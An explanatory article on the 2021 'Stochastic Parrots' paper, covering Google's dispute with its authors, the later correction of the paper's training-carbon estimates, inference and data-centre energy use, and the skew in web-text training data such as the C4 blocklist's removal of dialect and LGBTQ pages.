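# The 2020–2021 case against building ever-larger language models, and how it compares with later calls to pause AI training

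## Large language models in 2020 and the dispute over the paper at Google

In 2020 and 2021 a group of AI ethics researchers argued that developers should stop making language models larger by default. They wanted developers to consider first how much energy a larger model would use, what prejudices its training text contained, and whether anybody knew what was in that text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the main statement of this case, appeared in March 2021. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a better-known open letter. It asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but on different grounds.

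Five of the 2021 paper's seven authors worked at Google, which demanded its withdrawal and then parted with two of them. As a result, many people heard of the paper before they could read it. The dispute is hard to understand without some idea of what a language model was in 2020 and why companies wanted bigger ones.

### What a language model is

Bender and colleagues use the term "language model" for any system trained to predict a piece of text from the words before it or, in some designs, from the words on both sides. Such a system can score how likely a sentence is, which helps a speech recogniser choose between two things a speaker may have said. It can also produce text by taking the start of a sentence and repeatedly predicting what comes next.

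In *Stochastic Parrots*, an article for the magazine Science for the People, Sánchez García and Gasser use the English Bible to show how a program can generate text from word counts. The program first counts which words follow which. Seventy-five different words follow "In the", most often "day". To choose the next word, the program in effect rolls a seventy-five-sided die weighted by those counts. If it lands on "beginning", the program looks up what follows "In the beginning" and rolls again, repeating this until there is enough text.

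A counting program of this kind is an n-gram model, and it uses a short context, usually five words or fewer. The large models of 2020 replace the table of counts with a neural network, which can link the next word to a context of more than two thousand words. The network stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. The training data is the text used for this, which for these models is mostly web pages. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it.

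Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were building them into speech recognition and machine translation. Even early models that counted word sequences improved with more text. Bender and colleagues note, however, that adding parameters brought no noticeable gain in LSTMs, an earlier type of neural network. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, kept improving as developers added parameters and text.

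### Why developers wanted size

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured that improvement in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They then measured each model's loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Given enough data, the loss followed a smooth curve, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten cuts it by about 16%. These gains are small for such large increases in size, but developers could predict them, and the team saw no sign of the curve flattening at the upper end of its range. By the team's fit, the best use of ten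 times the computation was to train a model with more than five times the parameters on less than twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. Theorists are now more cautious about the curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local fits to experiments and warns that extra parameters are wasted when a model has too little data for its size.

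Bender and colleagues drew up a table of recent models. These are its main steps upward, with the developers added:

| Year | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| 2020 | T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
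| 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion | not given |
| 2021 | Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew about 500 times and the amount of training text about 36 times. T5-11B and Switch-C were trained on the same amount of text, though Switch-C has some 140 times as many parameters. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference between the two models, because Switch-C uses only a small part of its parameters on any one token. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did not dispute that this growth raised scores, and it expected the trend to continue as long as larger models performed better. It asked whether the gains justified the problems that came with them.

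Most people in 2020 encountered language models inside other software, such as search engines, rather than by reading text the models had generated. Google announced in October 2019 that BERT was helping its search engine interpret long queries. Schwab (2021) reported in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that by the time of the dispute such models were involved in almost every search in English. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in June 2020, was the exception and drew the most attention. It could write sonnets, jokes and computer code, and some investors expected it to remake marketing and journalism. But ChatGPT, which brought generated text to a mass public, was still more than two years away. The 2021 paper's warnings about biased models in search or classification software therefore concerned technology already in use, while its warnings about large volumes of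 synthetic text were largely forecasts.

### From the first draft to the order to withdraw

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team of about a dozen researchers. Gebru was already well known for a study showing that facial recognition made more errors on women and people of colour. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), published in WIRED, gives a detailed account of what happened to Gebru and Mitchell. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, cautions that the account seems to rest mainly on their side of the story.

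In September 2020, Simonite reports, Gebru and Mitchell learned that forty Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models. Two other teams working on responsible AI had attended, but no one had invited theirs. That month Gebru wrote to Emily M. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. She had not, and they decided to write something together. Bender brought in Angelina McMillan-Major, a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more Google colleagues.

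The seven authors worked fast to meet a 7 October deadline for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to a timeline in Bender's slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022). The paper surveyed other people's findings and took a position on them, without reporting new data or experiments, so much of its case depends on how well those findings have held up. By Bender's account, Google approved it for publication before submission, and the authors also sent it to more than thirty people for comment. Gebru mentioned the draft in October to Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, who replied that it was not his area but that he would learn from reading it.

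In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive in Google's research division, called Gebru into a video meeting and gave her about a week to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing objections to the paper, with instructions to read it aloud to Gebru but not send it to her. According to Gebru's notes, the document contained no specific edits. The objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. She titled it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know whose objections she was answering.

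On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to settle her team. The other email, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, went to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research division and their allies. In it she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was held accountable for the results, and accused the company of silencing marginalised voices.

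Kacholia replied the next day that Google would not meet Gebru's conditions and that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed, because parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced that Google had fired her, while Google has held that she resigned. Both accounts stem from her offer to leave at a later date, but only if Google refused her terms. Because Google chose an earlier date and cited her conduct, its decision looks more like a dismissal than the acceptance of her notice, although Gebru first raised the possibility of leaving.

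### Dean's objections

On 3 December Dean wrote to Google's research staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later work showing much greater efficiency, and raised the problem of bias but left out recent work on reducing it. A public statement from Dean, quoted in ACS's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*, repeats both points and mentions that some of the missing work on bias was Google's own. He also wrote that Google required two weeks for internal review, but the authors had shared the paper one day before their deadline.

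The procedural complaint is the weaker one. Dean conceded in his email that somebody at Google approved the paper for submission, so the disagreement is over whether that approval should have waited for more reviewers. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said publicly that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

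Dean was partly right on the substance. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), based on a draft that Bender had supplied, counted 128 references and noted that the draft mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias but argued that these fell short. The published version also lists compressed models such as DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, but argues that making them still takes a great deal of data and processing. It says little about reducing bias in an existing model, suggesting only in passing that developers might retrain on carefully chosen text, and concentrates on choosing the text beforehand. Dean's criticism on energy has held up better than his opponents might have expected, since researchers later corrected the paper's most striking carbon figure sharply downwards.

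Still, none of this explains an order to withdraw the paper. Authors normally fix missing citations by revising, and Bender said at the time that she was open to adding references. FAccT's main reviewers had finished before the story reached the press, and the conference accepted the paper on 22 December. A writer on Language Log found the published text so uncontroversial that it was hard to see how approving it could have hurt Google.

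It remains unclear why Google acted as it did. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper. Gebru and others believed that Google was suppressing criticism of a technology with commercial promise, and one employee familiar with the review process said research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams. Google explained only the secrecy, saying managers feared that Gebru would share their feedback inside the company.

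### Mitchell's dismissal and the missing names

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest within days. Meanwhile, Mitchell began using an automated script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. In a statement quoted by Kahn (2021) in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Google accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data off the company's systems. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Also on 19 February, Dean acknowledged that the company should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity".

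The paper was published at the conference in early March under four names: Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, with the affiliation "The Aether". The final manuscript had been due on 22 January, when Mitchell was suspended but still employed by Google, which was still refusing to let its staff appear as authors. According to the acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names on their employer's orders. Bender later named the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

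### The argument in outline

The paper first argues that larger models take more energy and money, and that the people most exposed to climate change are seldom the ones the models serve. Developers fill their datasets from the web, where some groups write far more than others and abuse is common, and Bender and colleagues expect models to absorb the views that are over-represented there. Datasets that large are also too big for anyone to document, and without documentation nobody can trace a harm to its source. The output becomes so fluent that readers take it for the words of a person who means them, although Bender and colleagues think the model joins words by probability alone. They conclude that developers should weigh the energy and money a model will take before starting to build it, and collect only as much text as they can document. These arguments are largely independent of one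 another. A cleaner electricity supply would weaken the objection about carbon but leave the data undocumented, and a model that turned out to grasp meaning could still have learned from text that nobody had checked.

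## Energy and carbon: how the cost of training was estimated and corrected

Bender and colleagues first argue in their 2021 paper that larger models use more energy and therefore cause more carbon emissions on most grids, while the harm falls on people who gain little from the models. They conclude that environmental impact should be the first consideration for models of this scale.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks whether it is just for people in the Maldives and Sudan to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is building models on that scale for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and floods in Sudan affected more than 800,000 people in 2020. The paper adds that the typical owner of a voice assistant can afford the device and speaks a variety of a language that it can handle.

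Each step of the argument can fail separately. A larger model might use less energy than a smaller one, the energy might be clean, or the benefits might reach the people who bear the harm. Even if the harm is real and unfairly shared, it may be too small to deserve priority, so the argument depends heavily on the estimates of energy use and emissions.

### The figures from 2019

Most of the energy figures in the 2021 paper come from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the energy used and carbon emitted in training several well-known models. They ran each model for up to a day on graphics chips (GPUs), sampled the power draw, and multiplied it by the training time its developers had published. They then added 58% for cooling and other overhead, the world average for data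 centres in 2018, and converted the total to carbon emissions at the US grid's average rate.

The estimate for training the smaller version of BERT was 1,438 pounds (about 650 kg) of CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts different greenhouse gases on one scale. Bender and colleagues compare this to a trans-American flight, which in the original table means one passenger's share of the emissions from a trip between New York and San Francisco.

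The estimate that became famous was far higher, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 for a Transformer developed with neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate networks and keeps the designs that score best. Bender and colleagues compared this with the 5 tonnes that an average person is responsible for in a year, which makes the estimate equal to about 57 years of one person's emissions.

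Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the computing time for the search cost about $150,000. A Google team had used the search to raise the best score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 BLEU, to 29.7. BLEU is an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human translations, based on the words and short phrases they share. Few readers would notice a difference of 0.1 points.

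Bender and colleagues do not mention that the carbon figure and the price describe different hardware. The $150,000 is roughly what it would have cost to rent Google's TPU chips for the search, which took about 32,600 chip-hours. Strubell and colleagues could find no public figures for the power that TPUs draw, so they based the carbon estimate on running the same search on eight GPUs for 274,120 hours. Renting those GPUs would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million, and the upper figure is more than twenty times the TPU price. In hindsight, that gap was a sign of an error in the carbon estimate.

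For the trend, Bender and colleagues relied on Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. In *Green AI* (2019) they repeated an estimate that the computation behind the largest deep-learning models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They gave the name Red AI to research that buys accuracy with computation, and wrote its cost as

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here R is a research result, E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments developers run along the way. Because E, D and H are multiplied, doubling all three means a result takes eight times as much computation. Performance rises much more slowly, as OpenAI's scaling curves also showed.

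The number of tuning experiments is easy to overlook and can be the largest factor in a model's emissions. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over 172 days in the logs of a language-analysis system that Strubell had helped build. Training the system once emitted an estimated 39 pounds of CO2e. All the tuning and experiments brought the total to 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much.

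Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that between 75% and 90% at each conference aimed at accuracy. They wanted efficiency to count as well, and proposed that researchers report how many arithmetic operations each result had taken. They called Red AI valuable but too dominant, and defined Green AI as research that gets new results without increasing the amount of computation, and ideally while reducing it. A 2025 systematic review, also called *Green AI*, found that researchers still widely cite this definition.

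### Working the estimate for GPT-3

In April 2021, a month after the paper by Bender and colleagues appeared, a team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The paper, by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, gave better estimates of the energy used to train five large models. The team included Jeff Dean, who had complained that Bender and colleagues ignored gains in efficiency. Google had a stake in the results, but it also had measurements that outsiders lacked, and OpenAI supplied some for GPT-3.

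Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The rest of the calculation starts from OpenAI's published total of 3.14 × 10^23.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
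|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 3.14 × 10^23 operations ÷ 24.6 trillion per second ÷ 3,600 | 3.55 million hours |
| Electricity for the machines | × 330 watts | 1,170 MWh |
| With data-centre overhead | × 1.10 | 1,287 MWh |
| Emissions | × 0.429 kg CO2e per kWh | 552 tonnes |

OpenAI measured the speed of 24.6 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's V100 chips, and it is about a fifth of their theoretical peak. Using the peak speed instead would give only about a fifth of the true energy. The 330 watts include each chip's share of memory, fans and the host computer, and the factor of 1.10 adds cooling and other losses in the building. The number of chips doesn't change the total energy, because ten thousand would finish in about 15 days and a thousand would take about 150.

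The carbon intensity of the grid is the weakest input. Patterson and colleagues used the US average because they had no figure for the electricity supplied to Microsoft's data centres, where the model was trained. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, estimates about 400 tonnes for the same model. It assumes a chip speed of 28 trillion operations per second, which accounts for less than half of the difference between the two estimates. They differ by more than a quarter even though the developer has published the number of operations.

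For scale, 552 tonnes is about what an entire passenger plane emits over three return flights between San Francisco and New York, or what some 110 average people emit in a year.

### Where the 284 tonnes went wrong

Patterson and colleagues estimated that Google's architecture search actually emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the 2019 estimate. Their group included the people who had run the search, so they knew what it had involved.

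Most of the error came from Strubell and colleagues' mistaken assumption that Google's researchers had trained every candidate design at full size. To save time and money, the researchers had tested the candidates on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best. A full-size model requires 2.3 times as much computing per training step, and here it would also have processed eight times as much text at each step. Together, with rounding, these differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Correcting the mistake lowers it to 15.2 tonnes.

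The remaining factor of almost five arose because Strubell and colleagues had chosen to model ordinary GPUs in an average data centre. Google used TPUs, which did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of electricity, in a data centre with 10% energy overhead instead of 58%. The local grid in Georgia offset a little of this saving because it was slightly dirtier than the national average. The original figure was therefore 88 times too high for Google's own search, and about 19 times too high for an average organisation that ran the same search. Patterson and colleagues accepted part of the blame because Google's paper on the search had spread the relevant details over several subsections.

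Much of the press coverage also mistook the emissions from the search for those from training a single model. Developers run a search like this once for a type of problem and then reuse the winning design. Strubell and colleagues listed training separately, and their table gives 192 pounds (87 kg) for training the same Transformer without the search. Bender and colleagues mentioned the search, but they too wrote that Strubell's group had "trained" the model this way, which it had not. Google reused the design in a chatbot called Meena and saved an estimated 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

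The 2021 paper's most striking carbon figure is wrong, although the correction came too late for Bender and colleagues to use. The $150,000 cost estimate holds because it was based on the search's actual running time, though cheaper rental terms would have reduced it to about $44,000. The broader claim that training the largest models emits hundreds of tonnes also turned out to be correct. GPT-3's final training run emitted nearly twice the mistaken 284 tonnes. The paper used the mistaken figure partly because nobody had yet published one for GPT-3.

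### More parameters, less energy

Bender and colleagues wrote that environmental impact "scales with model size". The formula supports this for a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token, because operations grow with parameters times tokens. But the two largest models in their table, GShard and Switch, are not dense. The figures below come from Patterson and colleagues, except those for BLOOM. All of them leave out any credit for clean power that a company bought.

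| Model | Parameters (billions) | Active on each token | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 | 100% | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 | 100% | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 100% | 1,287 | 552 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 100% | 433 | 25 |
| GShard | 619 | 0.25% | 24 | 5 |
| Switch | 1,500 | 0.10% | 179 | 72 |

Switch has almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet training it took about a seventh of the energy. A routing component in Switch sends each token to only a small, specialised part of the network, so training needed about a quarter as many operations as GPT-3. Google's chips also did nearly twice as many operations per unit of electricity as the ones OpenAI used. Training Meena, a much smaller model, took more energy than training Switch.

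These models did different jobs, and the table does not show that Switch was as good as GPT-3. GShard, a translation model, can be compared more fairly with a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters, which took about ten times as much computation to train and translated noticeably worse.

Where a model is trained affects its emissions as much as its design does. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model the same size as GPT-3, on a public supercomputer in France. Training emitted 25 tonnes of CO2e, according to *BLOOM* (2022), which summarises a detailed study of the footprint by Luccioni and colleagues. It used a third as much energy as training GPT-3, but the electricity supply explains more of the difference in emissions. *LLaMA* (2023), a Meta paper comparing several models, gives the carbon intensity of BLOOM's grid as 0.057 kg of CO2e per kWh, against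 the 0.429 that Patterson and colleagues used for GPT-3. At the American average of 0.385, also given in *LLaMA*, training BLOOM would have emitted about 167 tonnes.

Capping the number of parameters is the wrong way to limit carbon emissions. Such a cap would have blocked Switch but allowed Meena. Schwartz and colleagues, whom Bender and colleagues cite, had already warned that models of similar size can require very different amounts of computation. The 2021 paper asks researchers to report their energy use, run experiments where the grid is clean and weigh performance against energy use. It does not call for a parameter cap on environmental grounds. The evidence supports its requests better than it supports the concern about size raised in its title.

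### Training frontier models since GPT-3

The calculation for GPT-3 was possible because OpenAI shared the inputs. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed nothing about the model's training, so outsiders had to guess at the computation, hardware and location. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts GPT-4's training emissions at about 15,000 tonnes, the top of an earlier estimated range of 12,000 to 15,000. That is 27 times the figure for GPT-3 and equal to the yearly emissions of 3,000 average people.

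The method is only approximate. For BLOOM it gives 220 tonnes, while published totals range from 50 to 80 tonnes even though they count more than the final run's electricity. The estimate is too high because the method assumes the wrong location and power supply. The method also leaves out the smaller models that developers train on the way to the final one, which can account for half of the total or more. For BLOOM, the final run made up only 37% of the emissions from computation.

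In 2022 Patterson, Dean and several of their co-authors predicted that the carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink. The estimate for GPT-4 suggests that it grew instead, even if that estimate is wrong by a factor of three or four. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the frontier models of 2026 very probably took more energy to train, though any specific number would be a guess.

### The cost of a prompt

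Bender and colleagues remarked in passing that running a model (inference) might in the long run use far more energy than training it. This was already true for much of the industry. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference made up 80–90% and 90% of machine-learning work, respectively.

Using more energy in training can reduce a model's total energy use, which complicates the case against energy-intensive training. Suppose a model uses 10 units of energy in training and 90 in use. If doubling the training energy cuts the energy of each use by 20%, the total falls from 100 units to 92. Bender and colleagues accepted that a model that takes a lot of energy to train might be the better choice if it takes little to run.

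In the most careful measurement of inference so far, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues metered the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds, and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e. A year earlier it had used 33 times as much energy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt, but did not explain what the figure included.

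Google counted more equipment than earlier studies had, including idle machines kept ready for busy periods. Under the narrower boundary common in those studies, the result would have been 0.10 watt-hours. Other choices kept the figure down. It covers only text prompts, excludes training, and is a median. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so a minority of very demanding requests would not affect the figure, however much electricity they used.

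The carbon figure also depends on how Google accounts for the clean power it buys. Google subtracts that power, which lowers its reported emissions from 345 to 94 grams per kWh. Without the subtraction, the estimate for the median prompt would be about 0.09 grams, three times the published value.

In July 2025 the French developer Mistral published its own life-cycle study, carried out with the French environment agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. Elsworth and colleagues quote its main results as 1.14 grams of CO2e emitted and 45 millilitres of water consumed for a 400-token reply. Google's figures are 38 times lower for carbon and, at 0.26 millilitres, more than 170 times lower for water. Much of the gap probably comes from what each company counted and how long the replies were.

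Estimates of water use depend especially on what is counted. Google multiplies the energy its servers use by the rate at which its data centres evaporate cooling water, which leaves out the water that power stations consume to supply the electricity. The environmental section of the 2021 paper does not mention cooling water. A per-prompt average would have been of little use there anyway, because a litre matters far more in a dry district than in a wet one. Google plans to cool new data centres with air where water is scarce, but it uses water elsewhere because that saves energy.

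All sides in this dispute wanted developers to publish more. Strubell and colleagues asked for training times, and Schwartz and colleagues asked for operation counts. Patterson and colleagues concluded from the 88-fold error that developers should report energy and emissions themselves, because others cannot reliably reconstruct them later. Disclosure has been inconsistent. In 2021 Google's researchers published the training energy of four of the company's models, but in 2025 they published the energy used by a prompt and left training to future work. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in documentation that regulators can request, but they need not publish it.

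### Efficiency against growth

In 2021, Patterson and colleagues cited a finding that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. They wrote that the explosion in energy use that people had long feared had not happened.

In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity use by data centres grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The agency expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its newest outlook, from November 2026, puts the total at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

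Efficiency improved greatly over the same period, and the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional web search with simple AI-generated text would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the energy data centres use. But generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

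The amount of AI work grew faster than its energy efficiency improved. If each task took a tenth of the energy while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did about fifteen times as much work, counted in tasks of constant difficulty. The IEA reports that the big providers' active users only tripled, so on this estimate most of the extra work must have come from heavier use per person and from training. The estimate is rough because not every facility achieved the tenfold gain, but even with a much smaller gain, work would have grown faster than the number of users.

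So growth has had the larger effect, at least for now. This supports the direction of the first premise, but the main cause is not model size, which Bender and colleagues stressed. Total energy use now depends heavily on how many people use the models and how long the models compute on each request, and both can rise without any increase in parameter counts.

World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of it, and AI is only part of what they do. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) notes that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main sources of growth. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2%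 of the electricity sector's total. That is enough to justify estimating a model's energy use and emissions before training it, but it is harder to see why they should come before every other consideration, unless who bears the harm gives it extra weight.

### Who pays

The climate half of the fairness claim still holds. A tonne of carbon from Georgia or Iowa warms the Maldives as much as a tonne from anywhere else, and Maldivians have little say in those emissions. But the claim does not quantify AI's share of the harm. Even the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for all data centres would be about 1% of the 33 billion tonnes of CO2 the world emitted in 2018.

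Patterson and colleagues replied directly to the other half of the complaint, that the benefits go elsewhere. They called the 2021 paper's concerns legitimate, but pointed to GShard, which improved translation into English from 100 languages, with the largest gains for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. If two billion people used it, the training emissions per person would be smaller than those of a text message. GShard is evidence that a very large model can serve speakers of neglected languages, but not that most very large models did. GPT-3, with 93% of its training data in English, fits the complaint much better.

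Attention has since moved to the places where data centres are located. Growth in their electricity use is concentrated in the United States, China and the EU, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. Communities there increasingly oppose new projects, partly because they fear higher electricity bills. According to the IEA, a large new customer may raise prices where supply is tight, because it forces investment, but may lower them where there is spare capacity, because it spreads the grid's fixed costs over more sales.

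Most of these host countries are much richer than Sudan and the Maldives, and far away from them. Bender and colleagues added that, even in rich countries, marginalised groups are the most likely to suffer environmental harm. Testing this for data centres would require data on who lives beside them and whose bills go up, which national totals don't include.

Strubell and colleagues suggested that the energy for training a network might be better spent on heating a family's home, and Bender and colleagues also wrote that data centres take green energy away from other uses. Patterson and colleagues called this a fallacy, arguing that renewable supply can grow and that a big buyer's long-term contracts pay for new wind and solar farms.

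That reply is convincing as long as new supply and grid connections keep up with demand. By 2026 they were falling behind in parts of the United States, and developers tired of waiting for a connection were planning their own gas-fired plants beside the data centres. The IEA's satellite tracking showed that about a fifth of these projects had reached land clearing or construction. The agency thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of this gas capacity may be powering data centres by 2030, most of it in the United States.

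## Bias from web text, and whether larger models have more of it

A model that runs on clean power still learns from whatever web text its developers collect. Bender and colleagues argue that even billions of pages don't represent every point of view in roughly the right proportions. In their account, people drop out at each step between having something to say and appearing in the training data, and the same people tend to drop out each time.

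### From the writer to the dataset

People who are not online contribute nothing to web text, so it overrepresents young people and people in rich countries. Some sites are even less representative. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors, who write its text, put the share of women and girls at 8.8% to 15%. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI assembled GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the Pew figures describe the people who chose the pages, not necessarily the people who wrote them.

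Some people join online platforms but don't stay. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of Twitter users who received death threats and then lost their accounts, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Those harassed included trans people, disabled people and victims of domestic abuse. As such users leave, the platform suits the remaining users better and attracts more people like them. These cases show that this happens, but not how much text is lost as a result.

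People who leave may write on other sites, which a crawler has to find by following links. Some older adults in Britain and the US, for example, prefer blogs to large social networks for writing about ageism, and a crawler can easily miss a group of blogs with few links in or out.

The last step is filtering. For GPT-3, OpenAI started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained a classifier to keep the pages that most resembled GPT-2's data, Wikipedia and a set of books. Reddit users' tastes thus shaped a second, much larger dataset, and nobody measured what the classifier removed besides gibberish. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), the training text for T5 and Switch, used a blunter filter that dropped any page containing a word from a list of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Most of these concern sex, and a handful are racial slurs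 or white-supremacist terms. The list includes "twink", a gay slang word, so Bender and colleagues expected the filter to delete, along with pornography, pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another.

The paper concludes from this evidence that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are overrepresented in the data relative to the population. The figures do not fully support this, because they count people rather than opinions. A site whose users are two-thirds men may or may not contain more misogyny than the public at large. The paper makes a stronger case that some writers are missing from the data than that particular views are overrepresented.

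### What the C4 filter removed

A filter is the easiest stage to check, because researchers can run the pipeline with and without it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues did this for C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a month after Bender and colleagues' paper appeared. The team had ties to that paper, since it included Margaret Mitchell as well as William Agnew, whom Bender and colleagues credit with the point about LGBTQ pages.

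The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject. The list originally kept a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, a task where a false alarm does almost no harm, and it includes the word "sex". When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

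The filter was more likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 deleted pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. So the filter deleted inoffensive LGBTQ writing, as Bender and colleagues had predicted, though most of the pages in this small sample were the kind it was meant to remove.

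The sharpest differences were between dialects:

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in White-aligned English. Working backwards from the last column, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the pages if Google had used no blocklist, and the blocklist removed two-fifths of that. The earlier stages and the habit of writing web pages in standard English accounted for most of the exclusion. The labels are rough, because they come from a classifier built on tweets, and a Black author who writes standard English counts as White-aligned.

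The same pattern appears in where the pages were hosted, with 51.3% on servers in the United States. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have many tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites are presumably hosted abroad, so the true gap is smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for Nigeria to be fairly represented.

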